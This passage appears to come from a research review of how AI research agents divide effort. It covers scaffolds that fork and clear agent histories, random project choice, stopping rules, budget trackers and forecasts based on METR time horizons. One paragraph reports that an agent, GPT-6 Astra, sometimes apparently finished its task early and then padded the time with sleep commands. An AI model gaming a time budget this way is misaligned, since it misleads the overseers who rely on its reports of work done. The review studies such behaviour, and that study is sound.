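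In each of the later rounds, two of the four branches were told to pick a different approach and not to spend the session tuning, and the other two were not. An instructed branch won 81 of 178 rounds, or 46%, compared with the 50% expected if the instruction made no difference. Cai and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of branch as interchangeable.

This result shows which branches won, but not whether the instructed agents switched approach more often. An agent that builds something new has to outscore three siblings within 6% of the budget, and some of those siblings may be refining a design that already works. Like a greedy loop, the scaffold is biased against approaches that score poorly at first, though it gives them much longer to improve.

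### Results on 13 tasks

Cai and colleagues compared fork-and-flush with a single run and with the best of four separate runs, giving each method the same total budget. To average over tasks with different scales, they set the worst run on each task to 0 and the best to 1. Fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, the single run 0.47 and the best of four 0.54. It had the highest mean score on 12 of the 13 tasks, eight of which appear here in their original units.

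| Task | Single run | Best of four | Fork-and-flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing shapes into a rectangle | 88.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| Contest problem AHC014 | 23.7 | 20.7 | 57.5 |
| Contest problem p171 | 84.3 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Ordering 1,000 items by trial and error | 24.6 | 26.2 | 49.5 |
| Locating a source of groundwater pollution | 64.6 | 76.5 | 85.9 |
| Reordering a database | 26.90 | 26.93 | 27.04 |
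| Small image classifier | 0.429 | 0.560 | 0.572 |
| Breaking encryption (LWE-rec) | 155.3 | 141.1 | 144.6 |

The average of 0.78 shows how often the method wins better than it shows how much the method gains, because it gives every task the same weight. All three methods were within 0.14 points of each other on the database task, but that task counts as much as AHC014, where the score more than doubled. The AHC014 figure is also uncertain, since its five runs had a standard deviation of 29 and five development runs on the same schedule averaged only 41.0.

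On the classifier task, nearly all of the gain came from having four starts. Fork-and-flush beat the best of four by 0.012, but with four runs of each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.07, so there is no sign that the later rounds helped. Someone with $310 to spend on a small classifier could have split it evenly across four separate runs and expected much the same result.

The budgets were also equal only in tokens, so one method may have used more machine time than another.

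### What clearing the history does

Fork-and-flush combines forking with clearing the history, so Cai and colleagues tested each alone on 11 of the tasks, leaving out the classifier and one other expensive task. With clearing only, a single agent lost its history at the scheduled times. With forking only, the four branches kept the leader's history.

| Method | Average score | Tasks with a higher mean than the single run |
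|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0.45 | |
| Clearing only | 0.55 | 6 of 11 |
| Forking only | 0.57 | 10 of 11 |
| Both | 0.71 | 10 of 11 |

The gain from clearing alone suggests that the history is one reason agents stay put. Clearing removed only the record of earlier reasoning and left the model, the task and the files the same. Regularly compacting these agents' histories did not stop their runs from settling, probably because a summary keeps the agent's opinion of what is worth doing along with the facts.

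But clearing the history did not help reliably. It raised the score on the contest problem p150 from 123.5 to 160.8, far above every other method, but lowered it on p171 from 84.3 to 79.7. If the history were the main reason agents stuck with their current approach, clearing it should have helped on most tasks. An agent with no memory still finds a working program in its folder, and the obvious next step is to improve that program. It also has the same habits from training as the agent that wrote the program.

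One run on the shape-packing task shows this. After the fork, three of the four branches moved no further than a typical step between two submissions. The fourth jumped 43 times that distance with its first submission and landed in another basin. The run finished at 93.9, while the median single run reached 84.6. On the second kind of map, the jump was only 10 times a typical step, but still more than twice the largest step any single run took after the first quarter of its budget.

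If a cleared agent has a one in four chance of jumping, as in this example, clearing a single agent's history usually changes nothing. With four independent branches, the chance that at least one jumps is 68%, and the scaffold can keep that branch if it turns out well. Clearing also makes the branches more varied, and running several probes raises the expected best result only if the probes differ. That would explain why clearing improved on forking alone in 9 of 11 tasks but improved on the single run in only 6. On average, though, the effects of the two changes mostly add up. Their separate gains of 0.10 and 0.12 would together bring the average to 0.67, not much below the 0.71 with both.

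Some of the improvement comes from keeping the best of four attempts, which will differ in quality even when they all refine the same design and none leaves its basin. In one AHC014 run, all the branches stayed near the point where they had forked, and the run still finished above the single runs.

### When one long run is better

LWE-rec was the only task on which the single run scored highest. The agent had to recover the secrets behind 200 encryption puzzles from ten families of increasing difficulty, and its score was the number it solved. The single run averaged 155.3. Clearing the history lowered this to 148.4, forking to 147.0, and both together to 144.6. Taking the best of four separate runs gave the lowest score, 141.1.

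A likely reason is that success on this task accumulates. An agent can add an attack on one family of puzzles to its program without giving up its attacks on others. If one branch solves the seventh family and another solves the eighth, the scaffold keeps one branch and loses the other's work. Some of the agents' computations also ran for up to two days, and what an agent learned from them may take a long time to rediscover.

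Splitting is also pointless if every run would end at the same score. To find out when runs differ most, Cai and colleagues gave three small open models logic puzzles with between 10 and 100,000 variables. Runs differed most when a model scored about halfway between random guessing and a standard solver. They barely differed when the puzzles were very easy or hopelessly hard, partly because scores near the top or bottom of a scale have little room to vary. Cai and colleagues expect research tasks to stay in the middle range of difficulty as models improve, since people will give stronger models harder problems. That seems reasonable for research as a whole, but a particular task could well become too easy for splitting to be worth the money.

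### The ideal free distribution

In fork-and-flush, one scaffold decides how many copies work on what. When many agents choose their own research projects, perhaps nobody makes that decision, and each agent's best choice depends on what the others choose.

*On territorial behavior and other factors influencing habitat distribution in birds* (Fretwell and Lucas, 1969) introduced ecologists' standard model for this, the ideal free distribution. Suppose nine ducks feed at two spots on a pond, one receiving 12 pieces of bread a minute and the other 6. If all nine crowd into the richer spot, each gets 1.3 pieces a minute, and the first to leave would get 6. Ducks will keep moving until there are six at the richer spot and three at the poorer one, when each gets 2 pieces a minute and none can do better by moving.

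*Dynamical facilitation of the ideal free distribution in nonideal populations* lists three conditions for the ideal free distribution: animals can accurately see how good each place is, can travel freely, and share equally in what they find. Simulations and field tests have generally supported the theory. One often-observed deviation, according to Netz, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) in *Details matter when modelling the effects of animal personality*, is undermatching, where animals are spread more evenly than the food, with too few at the rich places.

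The ducks can see each other and move, but agents that start research projects at the same time often can't see what the others have picked. *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (2018) gives a version of the model for this case, in which every forager chooses a site at random using the same probabilities. In an ideal free distribution, all the sites that foragers sometimes visit have the same expected payoff, and any other site would have a lower one.

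For instance, two agents may have to choose between a project worth 10 and a project worth 8, where a second agent on the same project adds nothing. If each picks the better project with probability p, the expected total is

10 × (1 − (1 − p)²) + 8 × (1 − p²)

This is largest when p = 10/18, so each agent should draw at random with weights in proportion to the projects' values.

| How the two agents choose | Expected total |
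|---|---|
| Both take the better project | 10 |
| Each draws with weights 10 and 8 | 13.6 |
| They agree to take one each | 18 |

The same draw is an ideal free distribution if an agent gets credit only for a project that nobody else has chosen. An agent then gets 10 × (1 − p) on average from the better project and 8 × p from the other, which are equal at p = 10/18. If two agents on one project share the credit equally, the averages are equal at p = 2/3, so self-interested agents would choose the better project somewhat more often than is best for the group.

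An agent that is actually alone gets 9.1 on average from the draw, but would get 10 by taking its favorite. With many agents, the weights should be closer to equal than the values are. Ten agents facing these two projects should each choose the better one only 51% of the time, because at least one of them will almost certainly choose it.

### Research agents crowd onto the same projects

Averroes Labs, a research group, let 120 agents each choose a project in AI safety. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports that their choices were as crowded as if they had divided evenly over about 60 projects. When the same agents used a weighted random draw, the equivalent number of projects was about 890.

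If 120 agents each picked at random from 60 equally likely projects, an agent would have an 86% chance of sharing its project with at least one other agent. With 890 projects, the chance would be about 12%.

To draw a question, the agent divides its field into five to ten options, lists two or three example projects under each, and weights each option by how much promising work it contains. It then runs a line of code that picks one option at random according to the weights, and divides that option in the same way. It repeats this until it has drawn a single question that a first experiment could test. The agent has to use code because language models are unreliable at choosing randomly without it. It should also ignore crowding when it sets the weights, since the draw already accounts for it.

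Listing the options did not clearly help by itself. Agents that made a list and then took their favorite crowded onto the same projects about as much as agents with no help, so the spread came from the random draw. This makes sense if copies of a model tend to agree about which project is best, because thinking longer about the options would then lead them to the same answer.

The finding is good evidence that agents duplicate each other's choices, but it doesn't show how much research is lost. Averroes Labs could not measure what agents give up by taking a project they rate below their favorite. Under the ideal free distribution, more foragers also go to richer places, so the most even spread isn't necessarily the best. If a few projects in AI safety were far more valuable than the rest, 890 projects could be too many.

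Agents are also unlikely to adopt the draw without prompting. When agents looking for advice found only the study that recommends it, 1 of 28 used it. After Averroes Labs added a link to a page of instructions addressed to agents, 26 of 28 did. OpenAI's agents never opened that page in 221 attempts at reviewing the literature. Anyone running a group of agents would do better to put the draw in the agents' instructions.

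### Talking to each other, or starting from different ideas

In the two-project example, agreeing to take one project each was worth much more than drawing at random. *Atria Dawn* (2026) recommends adding communication channels between agents when their research directions are too alike. Whether this helps depends on how agents use the information.

*Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that worked for several days on fine-tuning a language model. Within the first hour, all four had chosen the same public dataset as their main source without running a controlled comparison with another dataset. They looked at only 43 of the 447 datasets available. Later they began freely sharing notes and trained models, and by the fourth day all four were refining one model and merging each other's variants of it. Attempts to diversify failed. Sharing results let every agent build on the best work, but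 it also led them all to work on the same model. To get the benefit in the example, agents have to use what they learn to avoid duplicating each other's work.

Different starting points may not last either. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), teams of five agents looked for ways to make a small language model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Some teams got no human idea, some got one idea to share, and some got five different ones. Across seven runs of each kind, there was no clear difference in results, though the teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead. The teams with five ideas gained nothing from them because their proposals converged anyway.

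Crowding can be worthwhile. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) points out that society can benefit when many scientists race to solve an important problem, though too many on one problem take effort away from others. Suppose each agent has a 30% chance of solving its project, and one agent is already working on a project worth 10. A second agent there would add 0.3 × 0.7 × 10 = 2.1 on average. If the alternative is an untouched project worth 8, the second agent should work on that instead, because it would add 2.4. If the untouched project is worth only 6, the second agent would add 1.8 there, so it should join the first agent.

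That calculation assumes the two agents succeed or fail independently. The eight runs on p171 differed enough that a second attempt would have been worthwhile, but the four agents in *Athanor* made such similar choices that a second agent probably added much less. An agent that picks a crowded project should therefore at least try an approach the others are unlikely to choose.

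## Deciding when to stop

However a scaffold divides the budget, each agent still has to decide when another experiment is no longer worth running. Stopping differs from switching approaches because the agent either ends the run or stops testing and acts on what it knows. The classifier agent, for example, could submit its network, or it could stop testing a design and start building on it.

Another test is worth running if its expected benefit justifies the effort. An agent may make this decision badly for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. It may lack a good estimate of the odds that the test will help, it may lack a good estimate of the effort required, or it may have both estimates but not act on them.

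### Not knowing the odds

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested language models on a version of Pandora's box in which exactly one box holds a prize worth 1. The agent can check a box, which reveals whether the prize is there but multiplies the final reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent can also commit to a box, which ends the game. Unlike Weitzman's searcher, it can commit to a box it hasn't checked. Finding one box empty also raises the odds for the others, so the agent can't simply rank the boxes by separate reservation values.

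In short form, the rule is to commit once the likeliest box's probability exceeds the discount. Committing is always right at that point, because no reward after a check can be larger than the discount. But sometimes the agent should commit even sooner. Let q be the probability of the likeliest box, γ the discount, and V the value of playing on if that box turns out to be empty. Committing is worth q, and checking is worth

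γ × (q + (1 − q) × V)

Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the agent checks the first box and finds it empty, the probability that the prize is in the second box rises to 0.75. An agent that checks the first box and then guesses the most likely location is wrong only when the prize is in the third box, so its expected reward is 0.9 times the discount.

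| Discount | Commit at once | Check once, then guess | Check again if the first box is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.864 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.616 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.559 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The first check becomes worthwhile at a discount of about 0.67. At 0.5 the agent should commit immediately, and at 0.9 it should keep checking until it knows where the prize is. At 0.65, under the short rule, the agent would check because 0.6 is less than 0.65, but committing is slightly better.

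Ding and colleagues gave 100 such games to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the model saw the odds and could reason before acting, it matched the best policy in 94% of games and earned 0.625 on average, compared with 0.649 for perfect play. Without the odds, it matched the best policy in only 23% of games and earned 0.476. Most of that loss came from missing information rather than bad reasoning. An agent that played perfectly but had to treat all three boxes as equally likely would earn about 0.50 if all the discounts were equally common. When the model saw the odds but could not reason before acting, it matched the best policy in only 20% of games.

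In a more realistic task, the model answered factual questions and could look up a document first, but doing so multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor. The model should look up the document when its chance of answering correctly with it, times the discount factor, exceeds its chance of answering correctly from memory. With a document it was right about 58% of the time, so at a discount factor of 0.5 it should answer from memory whenever it is more than 29% sure. But the model's stated confidence was far too high. Ding and colleagues corrected this confidence using other questions with known answers, then gave the model the corrected figure. The model then looked things up more often when doing so reduced the reward only slightly, and less often when the reduction was large. The average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293, a difference small enough to be chance.

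In another task, the agent had to answer a question about a data file without knowing its format. It needed the right separator, quotation mark and number of header lines. It could test each one separately or run code with a guess at all three, and either action reduced the reward. The filename contained clues, and a small trained predictor used them to pick the right option about 67% of the time.

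With those odds, all three guesses are right about 30% of the time. Suppose a failed run reveals nothing, and each test or code run multiplies the reward by 0.9. Running code first, and testing only if it fails, then gives an expected reward of 0.68, compared with 0.66 for testing everything first. If a code run reduces the reward as much as four tests do, testing first is better, at 0.48 compared with 0.42.

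When the model wasn't given the odds, it never ran code first, whatever the costs, even after reinforcement learning on the task. When it was given the odds, it changed the order of its steps to suit the costs. The reward rose from 0.229 to 0.240 without training and from 0.259 to 0.268 with training. The trained agent's gain was statistically significant only where code runs cost no more than tests. Where code runs cost more, always testing first was already close to the best policy.

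An agent can also learn the odds as it searches. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, studied the common practice of having a language model write a fixed number of answers to a prompt, scoring them with a second model, and keeping the best. Generating each answer takes compute, so it is like opening a box in Weitzman's problem. If the user knew the distribution of scores, Weitzman's rule would be to stop at the first score above the reservation value. The user doesn't know the distribution, so the paper's algorithm estimates the reservation value from the scores so far, adds a margin for uncertainty, and stops once the best score exceeds the total.

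For example, if scores follow an exponential distribution with mean m and each answer takes effort worth c points, the reservation value is m × ln(m/c). With m = 10 and c = 1, this is about 23. If the first few scores average 10 but the true mean could be 15, a reservation value based on 15 is about 41, and it falls towards 23 if later scores also average 10. A reservation value that is too high wastes a few answers, but one that is too low is worse because the search ends before more scores can correct the estimate.

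The margin that guarantees good results in theory is very cautious. At 95% confidence, it keeps the assumed mean 50% above the observed average for roughly the first 370 answers, so in practice the confidence level needs tuning. Kalayci and colleagues' practical version matched the quality achieved with a fixed number of answers while generating 15 to 35% fewer.

Belloni, Chen and Wei (2026) extended the idea in *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* to a company that can send each request to several models with different prices. Their method learns each model's reservation value from earlier requests. They proved that its total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests, so a hundred times as many requests would reduce the loss per request about tenfold. A single research run gives an agent far fewer repeated choices from which to learn such values.

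### Not knowing the cost

An agent may know how useful each option is and still choose badly because it ignores costs. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how many tools, such as database lookups, a scaffold should acquire for an agent before a task starts. Suppose one tool adds 0.5 to the value of the result and costs 5 units, while another adds 0.3 and costs 1. If each unit of cost subtracts 0.2 from that value, only the second tool is worth acquiring. A scaffold that ranks tools by usefulness alone can't acquire the second without also acquiring the first.

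Looking only one tool ahead causes another error. If a task needs two tools together, the first adds nothing by itself, so such a rule would stop before acquiring either. Feng and colleagues' method therefore compares stopping now with the best longer list of tools, and learns to estimate the difference from past tasks whose required tools are known. In live customer-service tests, it reduced the number of tools from 7 to 4.4 with about the same success. When all tools cost the same, a well-tuned threshold on usefulness is often nearly as good.

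Agents often don't plan around their budget, even when they know it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested web-search agents with a limit of 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. Gemini 2.5 Pro made only about 14 searches and 1.4 visits on average, and correctly answered 12.6% of a difficult set of questions. Lowering both limits to 30 hardly changed how much it searched.

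Accuracy rose to 14.6% when the agent was given a tracker. The tracker gave brief advice on using the budget and, after each tool result, showed how much the agent had used and how much remained. With the tracker and only 10 searches and 10 visits, the agent still scored 12.8%, at about two thirds of the original cost.

The tracker also helped a coding agent with the opposite problem. On 500 software bugs with a limit of 50 commands, the agent fixed 36.8% without the tracker and 55.4% with it, using about 46 commands either way. Many of its runs had probably hit the limit before it finished. Liu and colleagues tested the count and the advice together, so it isn't clear how much the count alone would help.

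Newer agents differ a lot in how well they follow a time budget. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on tasks for a stated time, from about a minute to 60 hours. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, GPT-6 Astra worked 12 times as long, GPT-5.6 Sol 5 times and Claude Fable 5.1 1.9 times. Fable adjusted its working time much more on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve. However, in 14 of 158 reviewed runs, Astra appeared to finish the task and then filled time by running a sleep command.

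Agents are also too optimistic about what finishing will take. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stopped recorded runs at each step and asked the model how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. All five models tested underestimated how much they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

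A tracker can't correct these forecasts, because it reports only what the agent has already used. Training helped a small model judge whether it could finish a puzzle, raising its accuracy from 25.5% to about 90%. But even after further training, the range it predicted for how much more it would use contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

Better budgeting doesn't fix weak work. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had a token budget for turning a language model's abilities into a program that takes little compute to run. Some agents did much better when the scaffold no longer cut them off at the limit, but most still produced programs that performed worse than the model itself.

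### Knowing both but not acting

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) gave agents a search tool that could stop returning anything relevant. Agents had up to eight actions per question, including the final answer. On separate copies of the conversation, the models labeled the failing tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one. When the scaffold forced it to answer, it was right on 114.

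The basic instructions didn't mention the limit on actions or that leaving a question unanswered counted as wrong, so continuing to search may have seemed to carry no penalty. When the researchers added this information, the smaller models did answer, but mostly with their last action. Waiting that long is reasonable if searches carry no penalty, but doubling the limit made the models search about twice as long for no gain. They also waited until the end when each search subtracted 0.05 from the score and a correct answer added 1, although seven useless searches would cancel about a third of the reward for a correct answer.

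The most effective way to make agents stop was a rule in the scaffold that allowed an agent only to answer once it had judged five consecutive results useless. With this rule, Haiku's average success across working, failing and recovering tools rose from 0.501 to 0.598. Putting the rule in the instructions instead worked only partly, and showing agents a running count of useless results didn't make them use it to decide when to stop. Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5 stopped partly based on the evidence, and it still used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have made it answer.

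Lin and colleagues found a similar benefit in recorded runs. Although the models were late to call a task impossible, stopping each run as soon as they did would have cut the tokens used in failed runs by 28 to 64%. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### When the odds are guesses

A research agent has to guess how likely an untried approach is to work, but a rough guess is often good enough. In the box example with a discount of 0.9, the agent should check first unless it is about 89% sure of the most likely box. A guess of 60% leads to the right action even if the true probability is 40% or 80%. Near 89%, a small error can change the decision, but the two actions are then worth nearly the same.

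Confidently wrong odds do more damage. Ding and colleagues corrupted the odds in the file task until the most likely option was right only 52% of the time. The trained agent's reward fell to 0.251, below the 0.259 earned by an agent trained without odds. When the odds were confidently wrong, the reward was 0.203. The decline was gradual, as they say, but the benefit had already disappeared at 52%.

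Correcting an agent's confidence requires a record of its past guesses. Before each experiment, the agent could write down the probability that the experiment will succeed, and later compare these probabilities with how often the experiments succeeded. One run usually provides too few experiments for this comparison. If ten of 20 experiments rated at 70% succeed, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 60%, so combining records from many similar runs would be better.

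Learning the odds during a run is also risky, because an agent's experiments aren't independent draws from everything it could try. If an agent kept trying similar versions of a low-scoring idea and applied the rule of Kalayci and colleagues to its own scores, it would see little variation, conclude that nothing much better was available, and stop. To avoid this mistake, it would need scores from other runs or from deliberately different approaches.

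How well a fixed limit on failures works depends on how informative each failure is. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at five for a tool that recovered after at most three bad results, and when recovery took longer, the rule sometimes triggered slightly too soon. In the earlier example, a research idea starts with a 50% chance of being right. After five independent failures of the small test, which confirms a right idea only 30% of the time, the idea still has an 18% chance of being right, while a single failure of the larger test leaves about 10%. The scaffold should therefore count failures of strong tests more heavily than failures of weak ones.

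The effect of a stopping rule also depends on whether it ends one approach or the whole run. The agents in the shadow evaluations left most of their model budget unspent, so a rule that ended the run after repeated failures could have left even more unspent. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave agents a slower backup search tool and disabled the main one after five useless results. With this rule, the agents' switch to the backup depended on the evidence. A research scaffold could likewise end a failing approach and leave the rest of the budget for other approaches.

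## What effort allocation means for forecasts of autonomous research

An agent that divides its effort badly can waste most of its budget on a long task, but it usually loses little on a short one, where there is only time for one approach. Forecasts of when AI will do research without people often start from tasks with clear answers, many of them fairly short, so they may leave this loss out. How much this omission matters depends on how quickly agents' results improve with extra time.

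### Returns to extra time

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven machine-learning research tasks. Both worked under the same conditions, with a starting solution, a machine with one to six GPUs, and a way to check their score. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agents.

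The agents led early partly because they could read the code in seconds, while people needed longer to read it before they could improve the score. The agents' weak later progress could mean that they settled on their first workable approach, or that they tried more ambitious ones and couldn't get them to run. The experts' separate attempts also came from different people, who probably had more varied ideas than copies of one model.

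Those models are long out of date. More recently, METR has studied people and agents working together. In a pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

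The speed-up of 1.8 compares the two models at only one level of performance, so it would have been the same if everyone using Fable 5 had stopped making progress after 4.4 hours. The participants could also redirect an agent that was stuck, so we learn little about how well either model would have divided the eight hours by itself.

### What a time horizon measures

Many forecasts use a different METR measure, the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. METR has people and agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the agent's successes. A simple version of the curve is

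p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 40 hours and b = 1, an agent would succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

METR states that its time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon might need only a day for a task that takes a person 40 hours. The 45 hours of a classifier run therefore can't be compared with METR's hours.

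The horizon also counts each attempt as a success or a failure. Suppose a task requires a score of 0.6. One agent reaches it in an hour and never improves again, while another needs ten hours but is still improving after a hundred. The task contributes equally to both horizons, though only the slower agent would make good use of a large research budget.

Much exploration hardly counts as a long task by METR's definition. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them. Testing twenty unrelated approaches is rather similar. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems, which is closer to refinement than to exploration. An agent could be very good at such debugging and still choose badly among the twenty approaches.

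To find out how long an agent can usefully search, we would have to increase its budget until its results stopped improving. The answer depends on the scaffold as well as the model. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agents, for example, benefited from extra days only when the scaffold measured their progress reliably.

### Where the horizons stand

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements, in a 20 November update that added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to The Information, as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

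The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their current level. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to include uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At the current growth rate, a 2.3-fold error in the horizon would move a forecast date by about four months.

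However, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Today's best models are well past the easy range, but forecasts based on the trend while models were crossing it would have overestimated later progress.

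The November update also included work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing an evaluation is rather like the work in the shadow evaluations, where agents had no score for judging whether an idea was working. But a useless design could come from a poor idea as easily as from poorly divided time, so these results are only indirect evidence about allocation.

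### How weak scaffolds understate ability

A benchmark score measures a model together with its scaffold, so a poor scaffold can make the score understate what the model could do. Fork-and-flush, for example, raised scores on most tasks with the same model and budget. METR limits this bias by choosing a suitable scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each test task to estimate how often a run succeeds. Someone who needs a result could instead run several agents and keep whichever succeeded.

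An example from METR helps estimate how much this would add. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed group.

| Runs per task | Tasks solved at least once | If every run had an independent 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
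| 2 | 58% | 75% |
| 4 | 65% | 94% |
| Unlimited | 67% | 100% |

Repeated runs lose most of their benefit because the agent fails the same tasks every time. On the simple curve with b = 1, raising the success rate from 50% to 65% is equivalent to making the horizon 1.8 times as long, or about three months of progress at the current rate. Even this gain requires a reliable way to tell which run succeeded. A better scaffold could add more if it changed what the agent tries, since the agent might then solve some of the tasks it fails on every run.

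### How quick scoring overstates it

Horizons may also overstate what agents can do in research. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. The bottom row below is a rough calculation that fits the kind of curve METR uses to the two success rates for each month.

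| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 0.8 hours | 2.2 hours |

If the horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, it is roughly 18 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's tasks. Some of this difference probably comes from how the two organizations count human time. METR's contractors are new to each project, while an OpenAI researcher already knows the code. If a newcomer takes three times as long as an insider, adjusting for this reduces the ratio to about six. OpenAI's researchers may also delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible, whereas METR tests its tasks beforehand.

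Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is wider when we require more reliable success. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks is about 12 minutes, and that the METR-style horizon for matched models would be 33 times as long. This ratio doesn't compare two direct measurements, because Naam estimated the METR-style horizon from an index that combines many benchmarks. But the two October success rates in the table imply a similar 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on the internal tasks, although this requires extrapolating far below two hours.

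Too little exploration on long tasks can't explain why an agent often fails at 20-minute jobs. It may lack information about the project or misunderstand the request. So even if the gap between benchmarks and real work is very large, poor allocation of effort probably accounts for only part of it. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI put the success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. That code is fairly easy to test, so quick feedback doesn't guarantee success.

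### What a shorter horizon does to a date

Suppose the horizon on open-ended research is k times shorter than the one on quickly scored tasks, and both double every d months. Open-ended research then reaches any given length later by

d × log₂(k)

With d = 3.6 and k = 10, the delay is 3.6 × 3.32, or about 12 months. Setting k to 18 gives 15 months and setting it to 6 gives nine, so the forecast isn't very sensitive to the exact size of the gap.

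It is much more sensitive to the growth rate. The table shows how many months it takes to reach a longer horizon, starting from 40 hours on quickly scored tasks and 4 hours on open-ended research.

| Target horizon | Quickly scored tasks, doubling every 3.6 months | Open-ended research, doubling every 3.6 months | Open-ended research, doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, a work week | 0 | 12 | 24 |
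| 160 hours, about a work month | 7 | 19 | 38 |
| 2,000 hours, about a work year | 20 | 32 | 65 |

If both horizons grow equally fast, the delay is 12 months for every target. If the horizon for open-ended research grows half as fast, the delay is 24 months for a work week and about 44 months for a work year. The ratio between the two horizons would then grow from ten to about 32 after a year.

OpenAI's figures provide some evidence on which column is closer. The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6 times between March and October, doubling about every five months. At that pace, by about mid-2028 agents would complete half of the week-long tasks that researchers delegate. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The agents improved more slowly than this trend suggests if researchers learned to choose suitable tasks, and faster if researchers became more ambitious.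 Most of the delegated work is also better defined than the kind of research question used in the shadow evaluations.

Fixing allocation would bring these dates forward either by lengthening the open-ended horizon once or by making it grow faster. A scaffold that doubles the horizon once brings every date forward by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months if growth is fast and 7.2 months if it is slow. Faster growth would bring distant dates forward by more than near ones. The gains from fork-and-flush and from instruction files were each measured at one time, with one model or pair of models, so they don't show whether better allocation would also speed up growth.

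### Acceleration at Anthropic

Measurements inside AI companies can show how much research has sped up without assumptions about time horizons. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team reviewed performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

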